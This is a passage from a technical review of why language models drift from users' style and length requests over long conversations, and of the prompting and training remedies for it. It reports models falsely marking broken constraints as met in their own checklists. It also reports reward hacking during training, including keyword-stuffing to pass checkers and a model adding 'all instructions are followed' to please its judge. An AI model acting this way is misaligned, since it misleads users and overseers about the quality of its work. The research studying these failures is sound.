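Xiang then raised the model's attention to the prompt by enough to offset uniform dilution. In a model with 160 million parameters, this cut α from 0.56 to 0.11 in a middle layer and from 0.65 to 0.25 in a late one. An equally strong boost to the text just after the prompt, used as a control, cut α only to 0.34 and 0.53. Dilution therefore seems to be why the prompt's influence fades in this model.

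Two of Xiang's other findings fit less well with Li and colleagues' account. Attention weights were a poor measure of influence. Trained models put a lot of weight on the first token and punctuation in the prompt, which carry little information specific to that prompt. A falling share of attention therefore needn't mean an equal loss of influence.

In a preliminary run, the prompt's influence also faded at about the same rate whether a person or the model had written the text that followed. The cone argument, by contrast, implies that a model's own text should barely weaken that influence. The result suggests that long replies can weaken a request, but it doesn't refute the cone argument, because Xiang's models were tiny by current standards and the two studies measured different things. *Rhea* (2025) similarly lists redundant model output that overwhelms the user's instructions as one of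 three causes of decline.

A model can keep following a request even when its internal trace of the prompt weakens. In one of Xiang's tests, Qwen2.5-1.5B had a system prompt to answer only in French, while the user asked in English for a story, one chapter at a time. After eight turns, 25 of 32 conversations had stayed entirely in French. With a boost to the system prompt that grew with the conversation's length, the number was 27 or 29, depending on the boost's strength. Xiang treats the increase as a trend, because the sample is too small to show a significant effect.

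### Stating a request without following it

The clearest evidence that models can recall a request and still fail to follow it comes from spoken conversations. *Style Amnesia* (Lin, Chiang and Lee, 2025) tested five models that listen and reply aloud. At the start of each four-turn conversation, the user asked the model to keep to a speaking style, such as a sad tone, an Indian accent or a fast pace. Automatic tools judged whether each reply had that style. In a second set of conversations, the researchers asked the model to restate the style before each reply after the first.

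| Model | Style | Correct restatements | Fall in compliance | Fall when the model restated the style |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Sad | 100% | 65.3 | 30.3 |
| GPT-4o mini | Indian accent | 93–94% | 49.7 | 14.9 |
| GPT-4o | Sad | 100% | 26.7 | 14.9 |
| Gemini Live | Sad | 97–100% | 21.3 | 17.3 |
| Gemini Live | Indian accent | 100% | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Step-Audio 2 mini | Fast | 57–83% | 27.0 | 29.0 |

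*Restatements at turns 2–4, and the average fall in compliance from turn 1 over those turns, in percentage points, from Lin and colleagues.*

GPT-4o mini correctly restated the request for a sad tone every time, but its compliance at later turns was 65 points below its first-turn level. Compliance was still down by 30 points when the model had just restated the request. Step-Audio 2 mini, an open model, often couldn't state the request by the fourth turn, so forgetting may explain some of its failures.

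GPT-4o mini's compliance fell much less when it restated the style first, although it evidently had the information all along. That fits the attention explanation, because restating the style puts it right next to the reply. "Remembered but not acted on" and "present but given little attention" may therefore describe the same failure. The model looks up the request when asked about it, but not when asked about something else, such as Lisbon's museums.

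Lin and colleagues also measured attention in Step-Audio 2 mini. A request to speak slowly received 8.55% of the model's attention at the first turn, 1.70% at the second, 0.90% at the third and 0.59% at the fourth. From the second turn on, the decline is close to what would happen if attention were spread evenly over the conversation and each exchange added the same amount of material. But these figures come from the model with the worst recall. The models that recalled the request but didn't follow it are proprietary, so the researchers couldn't examine their attention.

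Speaking style differs from text formatting in that a model has to produce an accent in every word, but may choose only once per reply whether to write a list. Still, the failures resemble those in text, because the models were best at maintaining happy and neutral tones and North American accents, which were also most models' defaults. When a model stopped sounding sad or angry, the words it chose often became less sad or angry too.

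Kruthof found the same gap in text. Each research plan had five to eight firm constraints, and the user kept asking for improvements with messages such as "Make it more novel." After each of the first five turns, Kruthof asked the model to restate the constraints in a side conversation that the model never saw again. The restatements were 97.3% accurate on average.

A model could restate the constraints correctly and still stretch or break at least one. With Claude Opus 4.6 as judge, this happened in between 7.9% (GPT-5.4) and 93.4% (Llama 3.3 70B) of a model's conversations. With GPT-5.4 as judge, the range was 42.1% to 98.7%. Claude classed most of these failures as mild, but human raters who checked a sample found outright violations in 36.6% of plans written under pressure and in 7.7% of those written in a single reply.

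The models' own reports were unreliable. Kruthof's prompts asked for a closing checklist of constraints. In 229 cases, a commercial model's checklist mentioned a constraint that the judge considered stretched or broken, and in 223 of those the model marked it as met.

When Kruthof followed two models turn by turn, the user's newest message seemed to affect adherence more than the number of turns did. Gemini Flash-Lite's adherence dropped mainly at the second turn, when the user first pressed for changes, but not when the user only wrote "Continue." GPT-5.4's adherence barely changed in either case. For a style request, a question that invites a list, such as the one about a rainy day in Lisbon, might create equivalent pressure.

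*Prompting Against Persona Drift* (Leins, Haase and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar gap in role-play, citing earlier work. Models answer in line with an assigned persona when asked about it directly, but show less of that persona in open conversation. In the paper's tests of four models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5, reminders reduced this drift but did not end it.

### How one lapse changes what the model reads

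Copying differs from the other explanations because the model's own behaviour makes the problem worse. A model learns from its training documents that text that already has bullets will probably have more. The numbers below, invented for illustration, show how this could work in the Lisbon conversation.

Suppose the style request is ten words long, as is each question, while a short prose reply is 40 words and a bulleted reply is 300. In one version of the conversation, every reply is short prose. In the other, the model writes bulleted replies at turns 3 and 4.

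| Turn | Words before the reply, no lapse | Request's share | Words before the reply, with lapses | Request's share | Bulleted share of earlier replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 50% | 20 | 50% | – |
| 2 | 70 | 14% | 70 | 14% | 0% |
| 3 | 120 | 8% | 120 | 8% | 0% |
| 4 | 170 | 6% | 430 | 2% | 79% |
| 5 | 220 | 5% | 740 | 1% | 88% |

*An illustration with invented word counts. The shares are proportions of the text, not attention weights.*

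At turn 1, the model reads only the request and the question about where to stay, so it has no earlier reply to copy. At turn 2, it also reads its own 40-word prose reply, which reinforces the request. At turn 3, it has two compliant replies to copy, but the question about a rainy day calls for several suggestions, and it writes a list.

At turn 4 the user asks where to have dinner, which needs only a sentence or two. The model's latest reply, a long list, makes up 79% of everything it has written. The list has also cut the request's share of the text to 2%, whereas another short answer would have left it at 6%. A second list would make bullets even more likely at turn 5. If the model returns to prose instead, the first list stays in the context but is no longer the latest example.

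A single bulleted reply can therefore weaken the request through copying and dilution. It could also change what the user asks for next. If the reply ends with an offer to draw up an itinerary and the user accepts, the next task also calls for a structured answer.

### Evidence for copying

Li and colleagues found that style can spread through a conversation without an instruction. Over eight rounds with another chatbot, the assistant gradually began to follow that chatbot's system prompt. It could not see the prompt, so it could only have picked up the style from the other chatbot's messages. The researchers tested whether this imitation caused the drift by removing the other chatbot's instruction, and concluded that it did not. The assistant was also imitating its partner rather than its own earlier replies.

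Xiang's study comes closer to showing that a model's own text can sustain a style. It had two small models write freely from pairs of prompts, then used a simple classifier to identify which prompt in a pair had led to a short stretch of output. After 512 tokens, the classifier could no longer distinguish prompts that differed in a detail, in phrasing or in genre. But when the prompts were in different languages, it was right 81% of the time for one model and 84% for the other, compared with 50% by chance.

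The models' internal trace of the prompt's language had faded, much like their traces of other features. Xiang concludes that the text itself kept the language going, because each French sentence makes another likely. But in every set of 32 texts from Qwen, 4 to 11 switched language, mostly to Chinese, the model's dominant language.

If formatting behaves the same way, copying can protect a style request as well as undermine it. A run of prose replies would keep the model writing prose even after the request had lost much of its direct influence. A chance slip or a question that suits a list could then break the run.

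Copying may also affect length. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, simulated users revealed the details of a task one message at a time. Models often attempted a full answer too early and then relied too heavily on it, even when it was wrong. Their attempts also grew longer over the conversation ("answer bloat" in the paper), which is consistent with models adding to their previous answers instead of starting again.

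Some of this growth was reasonable, because the user kept adding details and hadn't asked for short replies. Replies don't always get longer, though. The speech models in *Style Amnesia* used fewer words as their conversations went on, probably because there was less left to say about the topic.

### Behaviour that outlasts its instruction

A model that strongly copied its own habits should keep them even after the user cancelled the instruction behind them. Zhu (2026), in *Dead Text or Binding Clause?*, studied cancelled instructions in coding. The user asked for several extra, empty functions, later withdrew one of those requests, and then had the model write the code. A program checked whether the code included the withdrawn function.

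After the user withdrew a request for a function, Qwen3-8B, a small model, still included it in 1.1% of cases when the user had asked for two extra functions, 23.8% with five and 40.3% with eight. The larger Qwen3-Max never did so in 600 attempts, nor did Kimi K2.7 Code in 594. Qwen3-8B's errors began as soon as the user withdrew the request and were no more common several turns later. Sometimes a model wrote the function next to a comment saying it had been removed.

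The model could not have been copying its own earlier replies, because the scripts contained only user messages and it wrote code once, at the end. Either the cancelled request or the similar requests still in force must have affected it directly. Zhu suggests copying from the context as one possible mechanism but did not test it. The results do show that old text can keep influencing a small model after a later message has overruled it.

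### Where copying and attention make different predictions

In *SEQUOR*, compliance recovered at once when a new request replaced an old one, then often fell faster than before. Neither dilution nor copying alone explains this pattern. By turn 41 the context held 40 replies, most of which would have broken the new request, so a model that strongly copied its earlier replies should have failed immediately.

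If dilution is even, compliance should also start out poor, because a new request is a tiny part of such a long context. It should then barely change, since nine more turns add only about a fifth to the text.

A tendency to favour recent text would explain why the model followed the request well at first. Once the request was a few turns old, the many replies in other styles might have made the model less likely to follow it. Alternatively, the original request may have kept its effect for longer because models give special weight to the start of a conversation.

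In McMillan's study, Claude Code often went back to including the required comment after first omitting it, so an assistant evidently doesn't always copy its earlier omissions, at least in coding.

A cleaner test would take one conversation and vary only the reply at turn 3, using 40 words of prose, 40 words of bullets, or 300 words of prose. If turn 4 had more bullets after the short bulleted reply than after the short prose reply, the cause would be copying, because the two replies are the same length. If turn 4 had more bullets after the long prose reply than after the short one, the cause would be dilution, because neither reply contains bullets to copy.

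## What changes to the prompt can achieve

Users can't retrain the model behind an assistant, but they can change the prompt. Most prompting advice comes from developers, who know their models well but seldom publish the tests behind it. Researchers have tested some of the same techniques, though often on older models or on tasks that only resemble a request for short, plain prose.

### Describing the reply instead of the mistake

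Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* recommends telling Claude what to do instead of what not to do. In its example, "Do not use markdown in your response" becomes "Your response should be composed of smoothly flowing prose paragraphs." *Prompts in the Wild* (2026), a study of prompts found in software code, reports that about 31% of them contain at least one instruction about what not to do.

The closest controlled test of this advice is about word counts. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, gave models 100 short questions and required answers of exactly 5, 8, 10 or 12 words. They kept each task the same and changed only the wording of the requirement:

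| Wording | Answers with the right length |
|---|---|
| Do not fail to answer using exactly N words. | 50.1% |
| Answer using exactly N words. | 49.5% |
| Avoid giving an answer that is not exactly N words. | 46.9% |
| Never use more or fewer than N words. | 40.8% |
| Do not use more or fewer than N words. | 39.0% |
| Avoid using any number of words other than N. | 28.9% |

*Average compliance of 11 models, from Zhan and colleagues.*

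The plain positive request did better than most of the negative ones, but a double negative matched it. The three best versions all contain the phrase "exactly N words", which may matter more than whether the sentence is negative. Positive wording could also do badly. In a follow-up with nine models, compliance was 54.9% for "Answer using exactly N words", 48.2% for a longer positive sentence that kept the phrase "exactly N words", and 36.7% for "The total number of words in your answer should be exactly N".

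Wording mattered less when the target was looser. With a range of 8 to 12 words, six models complied 89.4% of the time with a positive request, 85.8% with "do not" and 80.6% with "avoid". When asked for a reply entirely in JSON, they complied more often with "avoid" (20.6%) than with the positive request (13.1%). These results are clearer evidence for short, direct requests than for positive ones.

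No published test seems to compare the instruction "no bullet points" with "flowing paragraphs". The studies in which models nearly always obeyed a ban on bullets gave both instructions at once. Even if models follow both equally often, asking for "flowing paragraphs" also rules out lists written as paragraphs.

Anthropic also suggests giving the reason for a request. Its example replaces "NEVER use ellipses" with an explanation that a text-to-speech engine will read the reply aloud and can't pronounce them. It also recommends writing the prompt in the style the user wants back, because removing Markdown from a prompt can reduce the Markdown in the reply. That would make sense if models copy the style of their context. Anthropic gives no figures for either suggestion.

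### Repeating the request

In its August 2025 prompting guide for GPT-5, OpenAI says the model may follow a system prompt's Markdown instructions less well as a conversation gets longer. OpenAI reports that repeating the instructions every three to five user messages led to consistent compliance, but it gives no rates.

*We Are What We Repeatedly Do* (Robinette, Hard and colleagues, 2026) tested instruction-following in conversations of 10, 25 and 50 turns. Each began with an instruction, such as to answer in bullet points, use a set number of sentences or start with a particular word. The researchers edited the assistant's early replies so that they all complied, then inserted a reply that broke the instruction five turns before the final question. The model wrote the remaining replies itself, and the researchers tried several ways of correcting each lapse. The table shows how often Gemma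 2 27B, an open model from 2024, complied in its final reply.

| Response to a lapse | 10 turns | 25 turns | 50 turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84% | 9% | 2% |
| Repeat the instruction | 86% | 90% | 88% |
| Explain the mistake and repeat the instruction | 87% | 91% | 88% |
| Replace the bad reply with a compliant one | 85% | 25% | 21% |
| Summarise the conversation and repeat the instruction | 89% | 93% | 92% |

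*Compliance with style instructions, from Robinette and colleagues.*

Repeating the instruction almost completely fixed the problem. Replacing the bad reply helped much less, so copying that reply can't have been the main cause in this model. The distance from the original instruction probably mattered more.

Smaller models behaved differently. In another experiment, Gemma 7B and Llama 3 8B followed an instruction nobody had given them because all the earlier replies in the conversation had followed it, so an uncorrected lapse also gives such models an example to copy. Reminders helped Gemma 7B less, raising its style compliance from 47% to 60% at 50 turns, and summarising the conversation lowered it to 41%.

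Leins and colleagues found that reminders reduced drift in role-play but did not end it. They also compared different kinds of reminder. Their models played a student with symptoms of attention deficit hyperactivity disorder in 1,200 conversations of 28 messages each. Some conversations had reminders on a fixed schedule, after messages 8, 16 and 24. Others had one only when the student's behaviour, as scored by four LLM judges, had moved far enough from where it started.

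| Content of the reminder | Fixed schedule | After measured drift |
|---|---|---|
| Two sentences telling the model to remember its persona | 22% | 27% |
| The full description of the persona | 35% | 38% |
| A correction of the behaviour that had changed | not tested | 87% |

*Reduction in the rate of drift compared with no reminders, from Leins and colleagues.*

Waiting for drift before sending a reminder had no clear overall advantage over the fixed schedule and required no fewer reminders. The content of the reminders mattered more, although the 87% is less certain than it looks because another model wrote each correction using the same symptom scale that the researchers then used to measure success.

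For formatting, a specific correction might be "Your last answer used five bullets, so put the next one in a paragraph." But Robinette and colleagues found that explaining the mistake to Gemma 2 27B added less than one percentage point to the effect of repeating the instruction. A persona takes a paragraph to describe, and a model can lose some parts of it while keeping others, whereas a request for one paragraph already specifies what to fix.

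The effect of the reminders in the role-play study also faded quickly. The student's symptom score, on a scale of 0 to 54, barely changed over stretches of conversation with a reminder but fell by about five points over stretches without one. However, the researchers deleted each reminder after one reply. A reminder typed by a user stays in the conversation, so its effect may last longer.

In other tests, too, reminders helped only partly. In *Drift No More?*, Dongre, Rossi and colleagues (2025) had models play customers and restated the customer's goal at turns 4 and 7. This brought the models' word choices closer to those of GPT-4.1, the reference model, but in some cases they began to drift away again.

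*Constraint Adherence in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* had models restate their brief after turns 2 and 4. The share of conversations in which a model recalled its constraints but broke at least one fell from 55% to 36% for Qwen3-235B, but hardly changed for Llama 3.3 70B and two Gemini models.

### Where to put the request

Mittal, who measured how a second task lowers compliance, also tested prompts that made the constraint more prominent. These prompts put the constraint at the top under the heading "IMPORTANT FORMATTING INSTRUCTION" and ended with a reminder to follow all the formatting instructions above. Compliance was 90–100% in every combination of model and task, compared with 69–88% for the ordinary prompts.

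This comparison probably exaggerates the benefit, because the new prompts were also easier. An ordinary prompt might ask for an article in capital letters and the answer to a trivia question. The new version dropped the article and asked for the trivia answer in capital letters. That left the model with only one task and made it clear which part of the reply the constraint covered.

A smaller experiment, with one to five constraints per prompt, isolated the effect of the closing reminder. On average, the reminder raised the share of replies that met every constraint by 5.8 percentage points for o4-mini, 2.5 for Llama-3.3-70B and 1.7 for DeepSeek-V3.1. Results in individual conditions ranged from a gain of 25 points to a loss of 20, but each condition had only ten prompts. Adding a general reminder at the end of a prompt takes little effort and is worth trying, but a gain of a few points is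 more realistic than full recovery.

Anthropic recommends putting long documents at the start of a prompt, with the instructions and question after them. It says this improves performance in all its models, but doesn't say whether it helps with length or formatting.

Software can also place the request automatically. *Role-aware Heuristic Episodic Attention for Conversational LLMs* (Hong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called REA that stores standing instructions separately from the chat history. A small model checks whether each user message should apply to all later replies, as "keep all future answers under 200 words" does. REA puts these instructions at the start of the context at every turn, then adds only the earlier exchanges that are relevant to the new question, in full or compressed form.

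On a test of standing instructions, REA raised Mistral 7B's adherence score from 5.76 to 8.18, but the score fell to 1.95 without the separate store of instructions. This drop shows that REA depends heavily on the store, but not how much an ordinary chatbot would gain from one. A system that selects old messages by topic will tend to discard an instruction about length when the user asks about museums, because the two have little in common. An ordinary chatbot that sends the whole conversation doesn't have that problem.

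Much of REA's gain seems to come from removing old replies. The score was 6.63 when Hong and colleagues kept every earlier reply alongside the instruction store, and 7.89 when they discarded all earlier replies. A user can do something similar by starting a new chat with the request and a short summary of the earlier conversation, much like the summary that worked best for Gemma 2 27B.

REA's recogniser caught 89% of standing instructions in a separate test, but 38% of the messages it flagged were not standing instructions. A missed instruction does more harm than a false alarm, because it may disappear from the context. REA was tested only with models of up to seven billion parameters, so its benefit for leading assistants is unknown.

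Developers who use GPT-6.2 also need to check where the API places their instructions. OpenAI's Responses API, which other companies' software uses to send requests to the model, has a separate field for instructions. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6.2*, the API now adds the text in this field after the rest of the input. OpenAI recommends using the field for guidance that applies only to the current request, and putting reusable instructions in a message at the start so that they can be cached, which lets the system reuse text it has already processed. OpenAI doesn't report which position makes the model follow style requests more closely.

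From GPT-6.2 onwards, editing earlier messages, including the model's replies, also makes the API drop the model's saved reasoning, which can make answers worse. Adding a reminder at the end avoids this.

### Settings for length

OpenAI introduced a *verbosity* parameter with GPT-5, which developers set outside the prompt. It influences the length of the final answer, while a separate setting, reasoning effort, controls how much the model thinks before answering. OpenAI trained GPT-5 to follow written instructions over the verbosity setting in particular contexts.

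The company behind Cursor, an AI code editor, found that GPT-5 wrote long status updates and summaries but sometimes produced code too terse to read easily. It set the model's verbosity parameter to low and added a prompt instruction to use high verbosity for code. OpenAI reports that this led to short updates and more readable code, though it gives no measurements. The parameter sets a general preference about length, so a user who wants fewer than 80 words or no headings still has to ask for that.

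Anthropic warns that Claude Opus 5 writes longer replies by default than earlier models, and that changing its reasoning effort level doesn't reliably change the length of its replies. It recommends asking explicitly for a concise answer.

Developers could once stop Claude from opening with filler more forcefully, by writing the first words of the reply and having Claude continue from there. Anthropic ended support for this with the Claude 4.6 models and now suggests instructing Claude to respond without preamble.

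ChatGPT's custom instructions are part of the prompt, so a request saved there can fail like any other.

### The costs of extra instructions

Reminders use little of the context. Robinette and colleagues estimate that repeating an instruction takes about 30 tokens. Their 50-turn conversations averaged about 4,700 tokens, so a reminder every four turns would add roughly 360, or 8%. The bigger problem is that users have to keep asking for something the assistant should already be doing, though a developer can have software add the reminder.

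Longer corrections can also reduce compliance. When Robinette and colleagues explained a mistake to Gemma 7B, rewrote the reply and repeated the instruction all at once, the model's compliance with security and alignment rules, many of which banned particular words, fell from 61% to 44% in ten-turn conversations. The researchers think that the banned words appeared so often that the model began to treat them as allowed.

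Reminders should also match the original request. OpenAI warns that vague or contradictory instructions can be especially damaging to GPT-5, because effort goes into trying to reconcile them. Adding "Keep it detailed but short" after an 80-word limit could create this problem.

An instruction that corrected one model's habits can overcorrect the next model. GPT-6.2 Astra is more concise by default than OpenAI's earlier models, so OpenAI advises developers to reconsider instructions such as "be concise" when they switch to it. Anthropic gives similar advice about a long sample instruction against bullets and bold, because Claude Fable 5.1 already uses less formatting than earlier models and the instruction can remove structure that the content needs.

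Cursor's developers found that an instruction to "Be THOROUGH", which had worked well with older models, made GPT-5 search too much on small tasks, so they softened the wording. A saved style request is therefore worth removing for a few questions whenever the model changes, to see whether it is still needed.

### Rewriting a weak request

Suppose the user in Lisbon had begun with "Don't be so wordy, and stop using bullet points." A better version might be:

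> Answer each question in one flowing paragraph of at most 60 words. I'm reading these on my phone while we walk.

Nobody has tested this exact request, and the evidence for its parts varies.

The 60-word limit has the best support, because strong models usually stay close to a low numerical limit, while "wordy" doesn't specify a length. *A Tutorial on Prompt Engineering* (2026) similarly replaces "Do not make the answer verbose" with a request for three bullets of under twenty words each. The number should be close to the length the user wants, because models often write nearly as much as a limit allows.

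Asking for "one flowing paragraph" follows Anthropic's advice to describe the desired form. This wording hasn't been tested against "no bullet points", but it also rules out a list written as sentences. The phrase "each question" extends the request to the whole conversation, which is a sensible precaution because many of the failures in Mittal's study involved a model applying a constraint to only part of its reply.

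The request is a single short sentence because Zhan and colleagues found that models complied less when the wording was longer, although they tested only requests for exact word counts. The remark about the phone is based only on Anthropic's advice.

A question that invites a list, such as what to do on a rainy day, could end with the reminder "One flowing paragraph, at most 60 words." The best evidence for repeating the instruction is Gemma 2 27B's recovery from 2% to 88% compliance after a lapse in a 50-turn conversation. Today's strongest models drift much less, so they may need the reminder only occasionally.

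## What changes to training and generation can achieve

Developers can train a model to give style requests more weight, or change how it chooses each token. Researchers have published methods of both kinds, but have tested them mostly on open models much smaller than the leading assistants.

### Comparisons that include a length limit

*Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), a study from Meta and New York University, noted that length requests were rare in the preference data that developers had released. It addressed this by adding such requests to existing comparisons.

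Suppose people preferred a 300-word reply to a 60-word one. The method makes two new comparisons from this pair. In the first, the prompt sets a limit of 310 words, which both replies meet, so the long one still wins. In the second, the limit is between 60 and 300 words, so the long reply breaks it and loses. If people had preferred the short reply, it would win both times.

The researchers started with 3,200 comparisons between replies, dropped 223 in which the replies were almost equally long, and made 5,954 new comparisons from the rest. By the method's own rules, the preferred reply should have changed in 1,894 of the new comparisons, but the paper reports 1,083. The researchers trained Llama 2 and Llama 3 models on the old and new comparisons together, and report that these models broke length limits less often than existing models.

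In one example, a user asked a trained Llama 3 model for help with handwriting. The model wrote 456 words with no limit, 70 words under a limit of 80, and 31 under a limit of 40. It had therefore learned to follow length limits while still writing long responses by default. Under a limit of 20 words, however, it wrote only that it would be happy to help, which met the limit but gave no advice on handwriting.

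In 2024, GPT-4 Turbo broke 49% of the limits in one of the study's tests, and Claude 3 Opus broke 37%. Strong models now usually stay close to a short limit.

### Rewarding replies that pass a check

A program can also score replies directly during training, without people comparing them. Pyatkin and colleagues, who built IFBench to test models on unfamiliar constraints, published a method for this. They took requests from a public dataset and attached up to six compatible constraints to each, drawn from IFEval's 25 types and 29 new ones. Most of their experiments used 60,000 to 100,000 prompts.

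For each prompt, the model writes a group of replies, usually 16 in these experiments, and a program checks each one. The training algorithm, called GRPO, then compares each reply's reward *R* with the rest of its group:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R)}{\text{standard deviation}(R)}$$

Suppose the user in Lisbon asks for under 80 words and no bullets, each constraint is worth one point, and the model writes four replies:

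| Reply | Reward | *A* |
|---|---|---|
| 60 words of prose | 2 | +1.4 |
| 70 words with bullets | 1 | 0 |
| 250 words of prose | 1 | 0 |
| 300 words with bullets | 0 | −1.4 |

*An invented example of how GRPO scores a group of replies.*

Training makes the first reply more likely and the last one less likely. Unlike a reward model, the program gives no credit for the extra detail in a 300-word reply.

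The table shows the results for a version of Tülu 3 8B that had already been through preference training.

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| IFEval, all constraints | 81.1 | 92.2 |
| IFEval, length constraints | 68.6 | 89.3 |
| IFBench, all constraints | 25.5 | 44.6 |
| IFBench, format constraints | 35.2 | 64.3 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (wins with an LLM judge) | 33.5 | 21.3 |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 84.3 | 83.2 |

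*Scores before and after training on checkable constraints, from Pyatkin and colleagues.*

The training included IFEval's types of constraint but none of IFBench's, so part of the skill carried over to unfamiliar requests. Training on up to five or six constraints at once worked better than training on up to three, even though the test prompts never contain more than three. Training on a wider range of numbers than the test uses worked at least as well as training on the same range.

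Models seem to need training specifically on length constraints. Leaving these constraints out of the training lowered IFEval scores noticeably, while leaving out format constraints hardly changed them. The model already met 94% of IFEval's format constraints before this training, so it had much less to learn about format.

The researchers also used the same programs to build preference pairs, each with one reply that met every constraint and one that didn't. Training on these pairs gave an IFEval score of 79.7%, compared with 89.7% for GRPO on the same prompts. The gap on IFBench was about one point. Hard prompts rarely produced a fully compliant reply to use in a pair, whereas GRPO can learn from replies that meet only some of the constraints.

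One experiment used short conversations in which the user gets an answer and then asks for it again with a constraint. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct did best on IFBench after training on a mixture of these conversations and single prompts, satisfying 72.9% of the constraints in rewrites and 54.8% in single replies. Such training is useful for requests like "now without the bullets", but the experiment didn't test whether the model would still leave out bullets several questions later.

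### Passing the check with a worse answer

Tülu's score on AlpacaEval 2 fell by 12 points, which suggests that its answers became less helpful, although its maths hardly suffered. The judge favours long, formatted answers, which could explain part of the fall. But the trained model answered a question about flower prices by repeating the required keywords, so it had plainly learned to meet the program's requirements even when that made its answer less useful to the reader.

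Pyatkin and colleagues tried to prevent this by adding a reward model. If *V* is the reward from the programs and *S* is the reward model's score, the final reward is:

$$F = \begin{cases} V + 1 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S > 7 \\ V - 0.5 & \text{if } V > 0 \text{ and } S \le 7 \\ V & \text{if } V \le 0 \end{cases}$$

The threshold of 7 was roughly the reward model's average score. If the only constraint is an 80-word limit worth one point, a good reply within the limit gets 2 and a poor one gets 0.5. A 300-word reply gets 0, even if the reward model scores it highly.

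This protection weakens when a prompt has several constraints. With three constraints worth a point each, a reply that breaks the word limit but meets the other two can earn 3 with a high rating, while a reply that meets all three but gets a low rating earns only 2.5. Reward models' bias towards length could then return through the bonus.

The model trained this way kept nearly all of its original answer quality, scoring 31.6 on AlpacaEval 2. But it scored only 86.1 on IFEval and 30 on IFBench, losing more than half of the gain on familiar constraints and about three-quarters of the gain on unfamiliar ones. Some of that difference may come from other settings, since this run used eight replies per prompt instead of 16.

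*Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following* (Yoon, Seo and colleagues, 2026) reports the same problem in publicly released models, which met more constraints but wrote worse answers after this kind of training. The paper's method, CALIF, gives a bonus to replies that the original model would assign a high probability if given the request without the constraints. A string of repeated keywords is an unlikely answer to a question about flower prices, so its bonus would be small.

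Such a bonus could in principle favour the default style, which the original model tends to write when given no constraint. Even so, compliance on IFBench improved in models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, while answer quality stayed near or above its original level. CALIF also beat the original models in 40 of 45 comparisons on benchmarks that use written criteria.

### Teaching a model to count its words

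Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *LARFT*, replaced the pass-or-fail check with a graded reward for exact targets:

$$R = \max\left(0,\ 1 - \frac{|L - c|}{c}\right)$$

Here *L* is the length of the reply in words and *c* is the target. If a user asks for 100 words and gets 130, the reply misses by 30% and scores 0.7. A 70-word reply also scores 0.7, and a reply of 200 words or more scores 0. The model can improve step by step because smaller misses score higher.

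The training included a second task because models have difficulty counting. The model was shown its own replies and trained to state how many words each contained, with a program supplying the correct count. This task's weight was highest at the start of training and fell gradually to zero by the end. The training set had 8,732 prompts with length targets from 10 to 4,000 words.

| Model | Before | Length reward only | Length reward and counting |
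|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 46.0 | 54.1 | 66.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.8 | 70.9 | 80.6 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.9 | 64.0 | 69.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.9 | 67.4 | 77.5 |

*Length Score on LIFEBench, out of 100, from Zhang and colleagues.*

Training the models to count barely changed their scores by itself. Llama-3.2-3B went from 40.9 to 40.7, and Qwen2.5-3B from 46.0 to 46.8. The counting training helped only when combined with the length reward, which reinforced the use of that skill.

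Counting added less on a separate test of short targets, where Llama-3.1-8B's average error fell from 12.7 to 6.6 with the length reward alone and to 7.0 with both. For someone who wants about 80 words, the length reward alone would probably bring most of the benefit.

Zhang and colleagues report an average gain of 20.9 points on three length benchmarks and an average loss of 1.45 on four general ones. The first figure is a loose summary, because it matches their results only if one counts the fall in average error on the short test as points and averages it with the rises in two scores out of 100.

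Llama-3.1-8B's score on school maths fell 8 points, from 82.5 to 74.5, although the paper's text gives 2.02 points as the largest drop on the maths and knowledge tests. Its IFEval score also fell, from 85.9 to 81.4, so the model got better at following length instructions but slightly worse at following instructions in general. Training with the length reward alone lowered the IFEval score further, to 73.4.

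The reward ignores content, although the researchers discarded very repetitive replies. The quality of long answers rose in three of the four models and fell slightly in the fourth. The method also rewards matching an exact length, so if the target is 80 words, a complete 60-word answer loses a quarter of the credit. This is wrong for a user who set 80 words as a maximum.

### Rewards based on written criteria

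He, Li and colleagues (*AdvancedIF*, 2025) trained Meta's Llama 4 Maverick on requests that a short program can't check, using a reward based on lists of yes-or-no questions. For a request about hikes in the Ozarks, the questions include whether the reply recommends five to eight hikes, describes each in one to three brief paragraphs, and replaces two trails from the previous turn.

People wrote the training prompts, and a model that had learned from experts' examples wrote the criteria. A second model, trained on human verdicts, judged the replies. That training raised its agreement with people from 0.515 to 0.728, where 1 is perfect agreement. A reply earned a reward of 1 if it met every criterion and 0 otherwise.

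After training, Llama 4 Maverick met every criterion in 66.4% of complex single prompts, up from 60.7%. The rate rose from 51.0% to 56.4% for instructions carried over from earlier turns, and from 42.4% to 51.5% for system prompts. The test was graded by o3-mini, a different model from the judge used in training, so the gains are unlikely to come only from that judge's quirks.

The conversations with carried-over instructions averaged about eight turns, and those with system prompts about eleven. The test grades only the last reply, and the earlier replies came from a model that the prompt writers had talked to. The test shows that training can help a model pick up instructions from a long context, but not that the model would keep obeying a request in every reply.

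Early in training, the model learned to add remarks such as "all instructions are followed" to win its judge's approval. The researchers added two criteria to every list, one against odd additions such as long self-evaluations and one against replies that stop mid-sentence, and report that this solved the problem. Without these criteria, the model also tended to write replies that were too long.

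Giving partial credit for each criterion appeared to work less well, with an average score of 53.6% instead of 58.1%. That would make sense for style requests, because a model can earn most of the credit with a long, bulleted answer that breaks only the two requests the user cares about. But the published results are doubtful. The model trained with partial credit is reported to do much better on carried-over instructions than on single prompts, while every other model in the paper does worse on them, so two figures may have been swapped.

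### Turning a request up or down

Steering changes a model's internal state, or sometimes its weights, so that a style appears more or less strongly. Because it can act on every token, it need not depend on the model looking back at a request from many turns ago. *DIAL* (2026), released in October, starts from the difference between what a model would write with a request and without it:

$$\pi_\alpha \propto \pi_{\text{without}}^{\,1-\alpha} \times \pi_{\text{with}}^{\,\alpha}$$

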